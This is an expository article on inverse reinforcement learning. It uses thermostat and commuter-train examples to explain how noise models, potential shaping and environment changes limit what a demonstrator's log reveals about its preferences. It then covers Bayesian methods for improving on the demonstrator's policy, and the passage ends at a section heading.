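# Inferring an agent's preferences from behaviour in an unknown stochastic environment, and using them to improve on its policy

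## What is observed, what is hidden and what counts as a better policy

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's preferences from a record of its behaviour. It represents those preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. Economists study nearly the same inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Much of the work in both fields tries to find preferences that explain the behaviour, or to build a machine that behaves the same way. A more ambitious aim is to use the estimated preferences to do better than the agent did, by the agent's own standards, in an environment whose workings are unknown.

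### A thermostat and its log

For example, a tenant sets a thermostat on winter evenings, and a logger records the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the chosen setting. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used similar data, covering twelve months of radiator settings from 47 flats. The observer has the log and wants to build a controller that suits the tenant better than the tenant's own settings do. The tenant is called the demonstrator, which does not imply any special skill.

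The observer sees the states (hour and temperatures) and the actions (settings), but doesn't know the tenant's reward function, meaning how much a degree of warmth is worth to the tenant against money on the bill. The observer also doesn't know the transition law, which covers how fast the flat warms up and leaks heat, or how far the tenant's settings fall short of the tenant's own wishes. These unknowns are hard to separate. A tenant might set the dial to 26° because they like 26°, because the radiators never get the room above 21° whatever the dial reads, or by accident. About a quarter of the households in the care home hardly touched their controls, and an observer couldn't tell from that alone whether they were content or confused.

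In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013), the observer sees the demonstrator's states and actions and knows roughly how long each episode lasts. The observer does not know the policy, the environment, the reward function or how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

### The definitions

A Markov decision process models sequential choice with five parts: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether that holds depends partly on what the state includes. For the thermostat, the state must include the wall temperature, or some proxy for it, as well as the air temperature,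 because walls store heat.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total of discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$ per hour, comfort ten hours from now counts about 35% as much as comfort now. Tossou and Dimitrakakis point out that discounting is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards over an episode of random length, where $\gamma$ is the chance that the episode continues at each step.

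The action value, or Q, is the expected total from taking one action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

$V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ denote the same quantities under the best possible policy, which in each state picks an action with the highest $Q^{*}$. The formula depends on the transition law, so even an observer who knew the tenant's reward function exactly couldn't rank two settings without knowing which states each is likely to lead to.

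Occupancy is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, a policy's average value is

$$\sum_s \mu(s)V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

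This is useful because it separates preferences, which enter only through $r$, from behaviour and environment, which enter only through $d^{\pi}$. In a log, they are mixed together.

Two further definitions describe imperfect agents. A policy is epsilon-optimal if it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in expected total reward compared with the best policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ge V^{*}(s)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

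This limits the loss but doesn't specify where the mistakes occur. The number $\varepsilon$ is also meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every loss by ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by allowing only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all states and actions.

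Softmax choice is more specific. It makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a')}}$$

Suppose that on a given evening a setting of 20° has an action value of 5 and a setting of 25° has an action value of 4. At $\beta=0$ the tenant picks each setting half the time. At $\beta=1$ the tenant picks 20° about 73% of the time, and at $\beta=3$ about 95%. Softmax is a noise model, an assumption that links preferences to imperfect or random-looking behaviour. When $\beta>0$, it implies that mistakes that lose more action value are rarer than those that lose less.

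Economists interpret the same formula quite differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, derives it from an agent who never errs. Each action carries an extra payoff that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't (the tenant has a cold, or a guest is coming). If those payoffs follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the agent's choices look like softmax to the analyst. In this interpretation, the values in the exponent include what the agent expects to gain from such payoffs later.

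Whether the tenant's policy can be improved depends on how the 25° evenings are interpreted. With the values still at 5 for 20° and 4 for 25°, and $\beta=1$, the tenant picks 25° on 27% of evenings. If these choices are mistakes, they lower the tenant's average payoff by 0.27 per decision, and a controller that always picks 20° recovers all of it. If they are responses to unseen payoffs averaging zero, the tenant gets an average of $\ln(e^{5}+e^{4})\approx 5.31$ per decision, while the controller, which cannot observe colds or guests, gets 5. The log is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the controller would raise the average payoff by 0.27 or lower it by 0.31.

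### Three meanings of "unknown environment"

Papers use the phrase loosely, and the differences matter a good deal for what a result is worth.

Sometimes the observer has no model but may run further trials. For example, the controller could try unusual settings on mild nights and see how the flat responds. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, call this the online setting and note that it can't be used where a bad trial could wreck a helicopter or injure someone on the road. Trials also show only how the flat heats up, not what the tenant likes.

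In other cases the observer has only stored data. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* defines offline methods as those that work with unknown dynamics and no further interaction. Tossou and Dimitrakakis work under the same restriction, with no formula for the transition law and no simulator. They also observe that some rival methods do without an explicit model but still draw trajectories from the real environment, so a method labelled "model-free" may still need more than stored data.

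Lazzati and colleagues quantify how the restriction affects the amount of data needed. For problems with a small, finite number of states, the data their online algorithm needs to learn the transition law grows with the number of states and actions. For their offline algorithm, it grows instead with $1/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is roughly the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that the policy behind the data reaches. If the tenant chooses some setting on one evening in a thousand, that rare choice alone can multiply the data requirement by a thousand. A longer log of the same behaviour gives no information about settings the tenant never chooses, and those may be the settings that a better policy would use.

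An agent can also misunderstand its environment. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in depth about their heating and found that many held what he called the valve theory, which is that a thermostat works like a gas tap and a higher setting brings heat faster. In fact, an ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off around a target temperature, so a higher setting doesn't bring heat faster. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

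Suppose the tenant comes home to a room at 16°, wants 20°, and turns the dial to 28° in the mistaken belief that this will heat the room faster. An observer who assumes the tenant knows how thermostats work will infer a preference for 28°, and the resulting controller will overheat the room. More evenings of data will only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The observer has assumed what economists call rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs about what follows from an action match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which estimate rewards directly from recorded transitions, without specifying a transition law, rely on this assumption implicitly. The demonstrator's ignorance is separate from the observer's, so it can add to either of the observer's predicaments.

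### Measuring improvement

The natural yardstick is the loss of a policy against the best one:

$$\ell(\pi)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\left[V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

Both values use the demonstrator's own reward function and the true transition law. The best policy has a loss of zero, and a new policy improves on the demonstrator if its loss is smaller. Scoring policies with the estimated reward function would be circular, because a policy built to maximise an estimate will score well on it however wrong the estimate is.

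The choice of weights $\mu(s)$ is debatable. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, weighted every state equally, and their reviewers objected that other weights might rank the methods differently. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that the policies from their best method were strictly dominant, in which case the weighting would not matter. A bigger difficulty is that computing $\ell$ requires the true reward function. Experimenters know it when they program the demonstrator themselves, but nobody knows it for a real tenant, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as how often the tenant overrides the controller.

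Behaviour cloning copies the tenant by fitting a policy to the recorded states and actions, without modelling the reasons behind them. As the log grows, the copy converges on the demonstrator's policy, including its mistakes, so its loss converges on the demonstrator's loss. In the two-setting example, a perfect copy picks 25° on 27% of evenings and, if those choices are errors, loses the same 0.27.

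The occupancy formula turns this into a bound. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the occupancies of copy and demonstrator differ by $\delta$ in total, their average values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This holds for any such reward function and in both directions, so a close copy can do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object to this limit on improvement in methods whose guarantee is to stay close to the demonstrator's policy. Even some methods that infer rewards aim only to match the demonstrator's performance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm comes close to the expert's performance on the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This guarantee is more useful for copying a superb pilot than for improving on the tenant's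 policy.

An observer could copy the tenant's policy and then always choose the tenant's most frequent setting in each state. Expecting this to improve on the tenant relies on the assumption that the most frequent setting is a good one, which is a claim about the tenant's errors and not part of copying. The assumption holds under softmax choice, where the most frequent action is the best one, so the method would remove every mistake in the states the log covers well. It fails for the valve theorist, whose most frequent setting on coming home is 28°, and the observer would then repeat that mistake every time.

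A reward function, unlike a copied policy, can also be used when conditions change. If the landlord installs a new boiler, the old settings no longer apply, but the tenant presumably still wants a 20° room at a tolerable price. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason to look for the objective behind the behaviour, though the transfer works only in principle, since many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

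### Origins

The econometric line of work goes back to Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm tries candidate preferences, solves the whole sequential decision problem for each, and keeps the candidate whose solution best fits the observed choices. Economists mostly wanted such estimates to predict how people would respond to a change in prices or policy, not to improve on Zurcher's decisions.

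In machine learning, Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal, characterised all the reward functions that would make it optimal, and proposed ways to choose among them. If the behaviour is optimal, the demonstrator's loss is zero and its policy cannot be improved.

In 2011, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis dropped the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. Their demonstrators chose actions by softmax, and their method combined estimating preferences with computing a better policy. In simulations, that policy outperformed the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function. The method still took the transition law as known. They expected an unknown environment to be harder to handle because, although tracking uncertainty about the environment is often manageable, computing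 the best policy under that uncertainty is hard. In 2013, Tossou and Dimitrakakis avoided this difficulty with algorithms that never estimate the transition law.

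## A two-step choice: what behaviour reveals about preferences

A traveller makes the same trip every morning and can go two ways. Route A is a direct train and is worth 0.8 to the traveller. Route B is faster but requires a change at a junction, where two trains wait at the same platform. The trip is worth 1 if the traveller boards the right train and 0 otherwise. Choosing route B gives no reward in itself, and rewards are not discounted because the trip takes at most two choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar pair of train routes to explain why someone who makes mistakes might prefer the route that is harder to get wrong.

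The traveller chooses by softmax with $\beta=1$ and allows for later slips. At the junction, the chance of boarding the right train is

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=0.731$$

Reaching the junction is therefore worth 0.731 to this traveller, not 1. In the morning the traveller compares that with 0.8, and takes the direct train with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{0.731}}=0.517$$

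The average trip is worth $0.517\times 0.8+0.483\times 0.731=0.767$.

An observer with a long log of these trips wants to build an app that gives the traveller directions. An app that copied the traveller's most frequent choices would always recommend A and earn 0.8, a gain of 0.033. An app that planned on the true payoffs would recommend taking B and then boarding the right train, and would earn 1, a gain of 0.233. Copying therefore achieves about a seventh of the possible gain. The rest requires route B. The traveller slightly avoids that route, which is sensible because they often make mistakes when changing trains. The app wouldn't make those mistakes, but to recommend B it has to infer that the traveller is reluctant because of the mistakes and not because they dislike the route.

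### Three readings of the same frequencies

The observer can read two frequencies from the log, 51.7% and 73.1%. Under softmax with $\beta=1$, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. At the junction that difference is $\ln(0.731/0.269)=1$, and in the morning it is $\ln(0.517/0.483)=0.069$ in favour of A.

Suppose the observer also knows that the wrong train is worth 0. Then the right train is worth 1 under any of the noise models below, because nothing follows the junction. A is worth 0.069 more than reaching the junction, but the value of reaching the junction, and therefore of A, depends on the noise model.

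| Noise model | Worth of reaching the junction | Inferred worth of A | Best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips the traveller foresees | 0.731 | 0.800 | B, then the right train |
| Slips the traveller ignores | 1.000 | 1.069 | A |
| Real tastes hidden from the observer | 1.313 | 1.382 | A, but worse than leaving the traveller alone |

An observer who assumes foreseen slips recovers the true payoffs, and the app earns the full 1.

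The model with ignored slips describes somebody who makes mistakes at the junction but plans each morning as if they made none. It is the softmax formula of the previous section, with the values of the best policy in the exponent. Skalse and Abate call it Boltzmann rationality and list it as one of the three models most of the literature relies on. An observer using this model infers that a person who expects to get 1 by route B but still leans towards A must value A at more than 1. Although the estimated reward function fits the log perfectly, solving for its best policy leads the app to recommend A and earn 0.8, exactly what copying earns.

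Economists interpret softmax as the result of hidden tastes, which add extreme value (or Gumbel) payoffs that the observer doesn't see and that average zero. For example, the "wrong" train may run along the coast, and on some mornings the traveller may want to see the sea. Arriving at the junction is then worth more than either train is on average, because the traveller chooses after learning that day's tastes. The value of arriving is $\ln(e^{1}+e^{0})=1.313$, which gives A a value of 1.382.

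A traveller of this kind has different preferences from the one at the start of the section but leaves the same log. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the hidden payoff of an action, averaged over the occasions when the agent picks it, is minus the logarithm of the probability of picking it. On mornings when the traveller boards the "wrong" train, the hidden payoff averages $-\ln 0.269=1.313$, for a total of 1.313. On mornings with the "right" train, the hidden payoff averages 0.313, and the visible 1 brings the total to 1.313 again. The traveller never boards the "wrong" train by mistake, and does so rarely because its hidden payoff must exceed the "right" train's by more than 1.

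The whole trip is worth $\ln(e^{1.382}+e^{1.313})\approx 2.04$ to this traveller. An app that always directs the traveller to A provides 1.382, and one that always directs the traveller to the "right" train provides 1. Even the better app makes the traveller about 0.66 a day worse off, so the observer should either leave the traveller alone or build an app that gets the traveller's input first.

Kang proves that hidden tastes of this kind are statistically indistinguishable from a popular machine learning model in which the agent gets a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its own choices. Both models produce the same values, policy and distribution of logs, so A is worth 1.382 in both. But they invite different conclusions about improvement, so an observer could know the reward function exactly and still not know whether to build the app. If the entropy bonus stands for something the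 traveller really enjoys, the trip is worth 2.04 and no plan beats it. If the bonus is only a convenient way to describe sloppy choosing, it shouldn't count. The remaining payoffs then average 1.07, and always taking A would be an improvement of 0.31.

### Many reward functions, one log

So far the observer has known that the wrong train is worth 0. Without that knowledge, there are four unknown rewards (for A, for setting out on B, and for each train at the junction) and only two measured differences. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state. The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions consistent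 with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions.

Adding the same amount $c$ to all three payoffs at the end of the trip gives another member of this set. With $c=-1$, A is worth −0.2, the right train 0 and the wrong train −1. Every trip ends exactly once, so every plan loses 1. The differences between plans therefore stay the same, and so do the traveller's behaviour and the best plan.

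This is a case of potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, the potential, and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path, each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. Once the discount is accounted for, these terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Adding $c$ to the three final payoffs corresponds to a potential of $-c$ at home and at the junction, and 0 once the trip is over.

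Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the idea for the ordinary, forward problem. Engineers often add small rewards to guide a learning agent, for example for getting nearer to a goal, and want to be sure these don't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward might, unless the engineer knows more about the environment. This limits what can be inferred in the inverse problem, because observing the best policy can't reveal whether the rewards include potential shaping.

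Cao and colleagues describe the whole feasible set for the entropy model, and therefore also for hidden tastes. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward function that has $v$ as its value function and the observed policy as its solution:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

In the train example, setting $v$ to 2.04 at home and 1.313 at the junction gives rewards of 1.382 for A, 0 for setting out on B, 1 for the right train and 0 for the wrong one, as in the table. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the traveller picks it: −0.659 for A, −0.728 for B, −0.313 for the right train and −1.313 for the wrong one. These rewards look absurd as a description of anybody's preferences, but they reproduce the logged behaviour exactly and, as in the first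 version, A beats "B, then the right train" by 0.382. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat $v$ as constant, as though the demonstrator never looked ahead.

Skalse and Abate extend the result to Boltzmann rationality and to rewards that may also depend on the next state. Under either model, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action fixed. Neither change alters how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the log was recorded. A short calculation shows that, for a traveller who foresees slips, shaping also preserves this ranking and is again the only change to $r(s,a)$ that leaves the policy the same.

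An observer who wants to improve performance on the same task in the same environment doesn't need to identify the reward function, because every member of the feasible set ranks the available plans in the same way. It makes no difference whether the wrong train is worth 0 or −1. But the observer does need the noise model. Changing the model from foreseen to ignored slips raises A from 0.8 to 1.069 and leaves the right train at 1. No potential can produce that change, because the change reverses the ranking of two plans. Skalse and Abate's result has the same condition, that the demonstrator chooses in the way the model describes. It also assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, which in practice requires a log that contains every action in every state many times.

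The ambiguity is larger when the observer assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose a traveller takes B and the right train every day. The observer can then infer only that this plan is at least as good as the others. Route A might be worth 0.99 or −50. If engineering works close the right train's line for a week, the app has to choose between A and the wrong train, and the log doesn't help it choose. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except the smallest, with one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. The observer can learn more from the softmax traveller, provided it knows how the slips arise, because the frequency of each slip measures how much worse it is than the best choice.

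The observer would also go badly wrong by assuming that the fallible traveller's log came from an optimal agent. An optimal agent takes two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good. Since the traveller uses both routes and both trains, the observer would have to conclude that all three outcomes are worth the same, and that every app would serve the traveller equally well.

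### When the connection can fail

Suppose the railway changes its timetable, and route B now reaches the junction in time for the last connection with probability $\tfrac12$. If the connection is missed, the trip is worth 0. With the true payoffs, A is the best choice, since it is worth 0.8 and B has an expected value of $\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=0.5$.

An observer who settled on the version with $c=-1$ assigns a reward of −0.2 to route A, 0 to the right train and −1 to the wrong one. The log contains no missed connections, so the observer has no estimate of their reward and leaves it at 0. Route B now looks worth $\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 0=0$, better than −0.2, so the app recommends B and the traveller loses 0.3 a day. The same happens for any $c$ below −0.6, although all of these reward functions were as good as the true one under the old timetable.

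This happens because the shaping term depends on the transition law $P$, which the new timetable changes. For $c=-1$ the potential is 1 at home and at the junction. Under the old timetable, the shaping term for setting out on B was $1-1=0$. The observer still uses that value, which is correct only if the trains always connect. Under the new timetable the term should be $\tfrac12\times 1-1=-0.5$, and with this correction A comes out ahead by 0.3, as it should.

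This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which holds for every transition law. Their rewards also depend on the next state, so a missed connection would have its own shaping term and the mistake wouldn't arise. But an observer who has never seen a missed connection can't know what that term should be. Skalse and Abate note that S′-redistribution can assign any number to a transition that never happens.

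Their own example is more drastic. A robot moves on a grid with a slippery floor, so the command "right" moves it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. They describe two reward functions that both give an average of 1 for the command "right" and −1 for "left" on this floor, but are opposites on a dry floor, where each command moves the robot straight. For example, one function could give 1 for any move to the right. The other could give −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Watching the robot on the slippery floor cannot show which function it has, and an observer who picked the wrong one would send it in the wrong direction every time on the dry floor.

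Skalse and Abate turn this into a general theorem. They define a distance between reward functions, from 0 to 1, that bounds how much an observer can lose by planning with one when the other is true. If the new transition law differs from the old one, even in a single state, the feasible set contains reward functions that lie the maximum distance apart under the new law. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that a small change in the environment causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

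A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the reward for entering some state rises by $\gamma X$ and the reward for leaving it falls by $X$. This makes no difference to an agent with discount factor $\gamma$, but for an agent with discount factor $\gamma'$ it changes the value of entering the state by $(\gamma-\gamma')X$. Since $X$ can be arbitrarily large, this change can outweigh everything else in the reward function. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, for example, an $X$ of 100 changes the value by 5.

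These are worst cases, so they do not imply that a typical estimate fails on a typical new timetable. In the train example, positive values of $c$ do no harm, and neither does −0.5. Skalse and Abate observe that restricting the candidates can remove some of the problem. If the observer knew, for instance, that the true reward function is nonzero for only one kind of transition, no two candidates would differ by potential shaping. But the restriction has to be true of the demonstrator, and the observer can't confirm that from the log.

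### Anchors

Economists usually remove the free numbers by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in each state. They often choose "buy nothing" or "stay put", set its payoff to zero, and measure all other payoffs relative to this reference action. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) contains the classic result. It shows that the observed choices determine all the other payoffs if the analyst knows the distribution of the hidden tastes and the discount factor, and fixes the payoff of the reference action.

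There is one anchor per state, matching the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues counted. In the train example, the anchors were taking the wrong train at the junction and, easier to miss, setting out on route B in the morning. With both set to zero, each noise model in the table gave a single value for A.

An anchor adds information only if the analyst knows it is correct, for example that the wrong train is worth nothing to the traveller because it goes to the depot. An analyst who sets that value to zero for convenience has implicitly chosen a value of $c$. As long as the timetable stays the same, the choice doesn't affect the fit or the best plan, so nobody will notice it. It matters only when somebody uses the estimates to predict what happens under a different timetable, which is often why economists wanted them.

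### Watching the same preferences in several environments

The observer could instead keep watching after the timetable changes. Suppose the traveller knows the new odds and still allows for slips, and that missing the connection and setting out on B are both known to be worth 0. If the true payoffs have $c=0$, the traveller compares 0.8 with $\tfrac12\times 0.731$ and takes A on 60.7% of mornings. If they have $c=-1$, the share is 48.4%. The observer could not have told these two reward functions apart from any log of the old timetable, but they now predict different behaviour.

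For the entropy model, Cao and colleagues prove the general theorem that an observer can determine a reward function up to a constant from the policies of two agents who share it but face sufficiently different transition laws or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a way to picture what "sufficiently different" means. Identification fails if two nontrivial potentials, one in each environment, can turn the original reward function into the same new one, which then also fits both agents' policies.

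The leftover constant is harmless in the theorem's setting, where the process runs forever and every policy collects the constant at every step. It can matter in a trip that ends, because routes can differ in length. A bonus of 0.5 per step would add 0.5 to route A and 1 to route B, which would change the traveller's choice.

"Sufficiently different" is also a matter of degree. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations linking the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the inferred rewards. In the train example, both timetables identify $c$ in principle, but one requires far more data. If the connection fails half the time, the predictions for $c=0$ and $c=-1$ are 12 percentage points apart, and about 60 mornings are enough to separate them by two standard errors. If it fails one time in twenty, the predictions are only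 1.2 points apart, and the same separation takes about 6,400 mornings, or more than 17 years of daily trips.

The theorem also requires preferences to stay the same while the environment changes, which is plausible for one traveller under two timetables. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two sources of data as two experts, each acting optimally for the same reward function in a separate environment. Sharing a reward function may be a fine assumption for machines built to one specification, but for two commuters it means assuming that they want the same things, which is much of what an observer would like to find out.

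Since environments differ so much in what they reveal, it helps to choose them well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, develops a method for choosing them. It suits cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, as in a robotics laboratory that can easily alter an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner has a list of possible environments. It first requests demonstrations in each in turn, until its estimate of the reward function is reliable enough to guide its choice of environment. After that it always picks the environment with the largest information gain, meaning the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function on which it has little data so far.

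The method guarantees that after $n$ rounds, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of how many environments the list contains. The rate is the same for environments that aren't on the list, but some error may remain that more data can't remove. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The analysis also shows that demonstrations in any single environment provide exactly zero information about a shaping direction, so more demonstrations in that environment don't help. In the train example, $c$ is such a direction as long as the connection never fails.

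The guarantee again assumes a noise model, in which the expert chooses by softmax with a known degree of randomness. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert departs from the model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

Additional environments don't necessarily reveal which noise model is right, either. Suppose the observer watches the fallible traveller under every possible timetable, with every degree of reliability, and still assumes that a missed connection and setting out on B are each worth 0. The choices between A and B then settle two numbers, 0.8 for route A and 0.731 for reaching the junction. The three noise models account for these numbers with different values for the two trains. With foreseen slips, the right train is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With ignored slips, the values are 0.731 and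 −0.269, and with hidden tastes they are 0.418 and −0.582. Each model fits the choices under every timetable perfectly, but only with foreseen slips would the observer conclude that the traveller should take route B when the connection is safe.

A fact from outside the log would let the observer tell the three models apart. If the observer knows for certain that the wrong train is worth 0, and the connection fails half the time, the models predict that the traveller will take A on 61%, 64% and 67% of mornings. A few thousand mornings would be enough to distinguish these rates.

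## Mazes, blackjack and tic-tac-toe: Bayesian estimates from simulated play

Real logs are short, so an observer must handle sampling error as well as the ambiguities that remain with perfect data. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one. The observer starts with a prior, which describes what the demonstrator might plausibly want, and updates it with the log to get a posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the approach back to a 2007 method by Ramachandran and Amir. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised that method in 2011 for a known transition law, and Tossou and Dimitrakakis adapted it to an unknown one in 2013. Both pairs programmed their own demonstrators, so they could calculate the loss directly.

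### Sampling reward functions

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis define a joint prior in two stages. The first is a distribution over reward functions $r$, and the second is a distribution over policies for each reward function. In the version they tested, the policy is softmax with the values of the best policy in the exponent, so the second stage reduces to a prior on $\beta$. The posterior, given a log $D$ of $T$ steps, is

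$$p(r,\beta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(r)\,p(\beta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{r,\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The full probability of the log also includes the probability of each move from state to state. These probabilities depend only on the environment, so they are the same for every reward function and cancel. The observer still needs the transition law to compute the action values that $\pi_{r,\beta}$ depends on.

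No formula gives this posterior directly, so the observer draws samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare the probabilities of two candidates:

1. Draw a candidate reward function and a candidate $\beta$ from the prior.
2. Solve the decision problem for that reward function, using the known transition law, and form the softmax policy.
3. Calculate the probability that this policy would have produced the logged actions.
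4. If that probability is higher than the current sample's, move to the candidate. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, or else count the current sample again.

Suppose the log covers a single state in which the demonstrator chose the first of two actions 8 times out of 10. If the current sample makes the two actions equally good, the logged choices have a probability of $0.5^{10}\approx 0.00098$. If the next candidate has a scaled value difference of 1 in favour of the first action, the probability rises to $0.731^{8}\times 0.269^{2}\approx 0.0059$, so the sampler moves to it. If the candidate after that has a difference of 3, the probability falls to about 0.0015, and the sampler moves to it with probability 0.26. Over many steps, the sampler visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability.

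The paper's pseudocode also divides the probability in step 3 by the prior density. This looks like a mistake, because the candidates are already drawn from the prior, so the extra division would cancel the prior on $\beta$. The derivation in the paper's text leads to the rule given here.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so when the transition law is known, the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the best policy for the average reward function. The observer therefore doesn't need to plan separately for each sampled reward function.

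### Random environments and mazes

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the sampler in two kinds of randomly generated environment. In the first, each of four actions led to a random state drawn from about a quarter of the states. The second was a grid maze, in which a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. For each setting, they generated 100 environments, gave all methods the same softmax demonstrations, and drew 10,000 samples per demonstration, discarding the first 2,000.

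The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, had a clearly smaller loss than the demonstrator in both kinds of environment, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Its loss fell further as the demonstrations got longer. Policies that kept some randomness generally did worse. A second sampler, which also estimated the rewards the demonstrator had received at each step, had a loss between those of the demonstrator and the basic sampler, and its results were less consistent.

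None of the three older methods beat the demonstrator on average. Ng and Russell's linear-programming method assumes that the demonstrated policy is optimal, which was false here. Ramachandran and Amir's policy walk only slightly improved on the reward function it started from. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame its restrictive prior. Another possible reason is that the formula they attribute to it scores a reward function by the values of the logged actions without comparing them with the alternatives, so adding the same bonus to every reward raises the score without changing any choice. MWAL, a game-theoretic algorithm, stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it.

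These results show that an observer can improve on a noisy demonstrator when the observer's assumptions are right. The demonstrators followed exactly the softmax formula that the sampler assumed, without foreseeing their own slips, and their rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior. The experiments did not include demonstrators who made other kinds of mistakes.

### A prior on how good the demonstrator is

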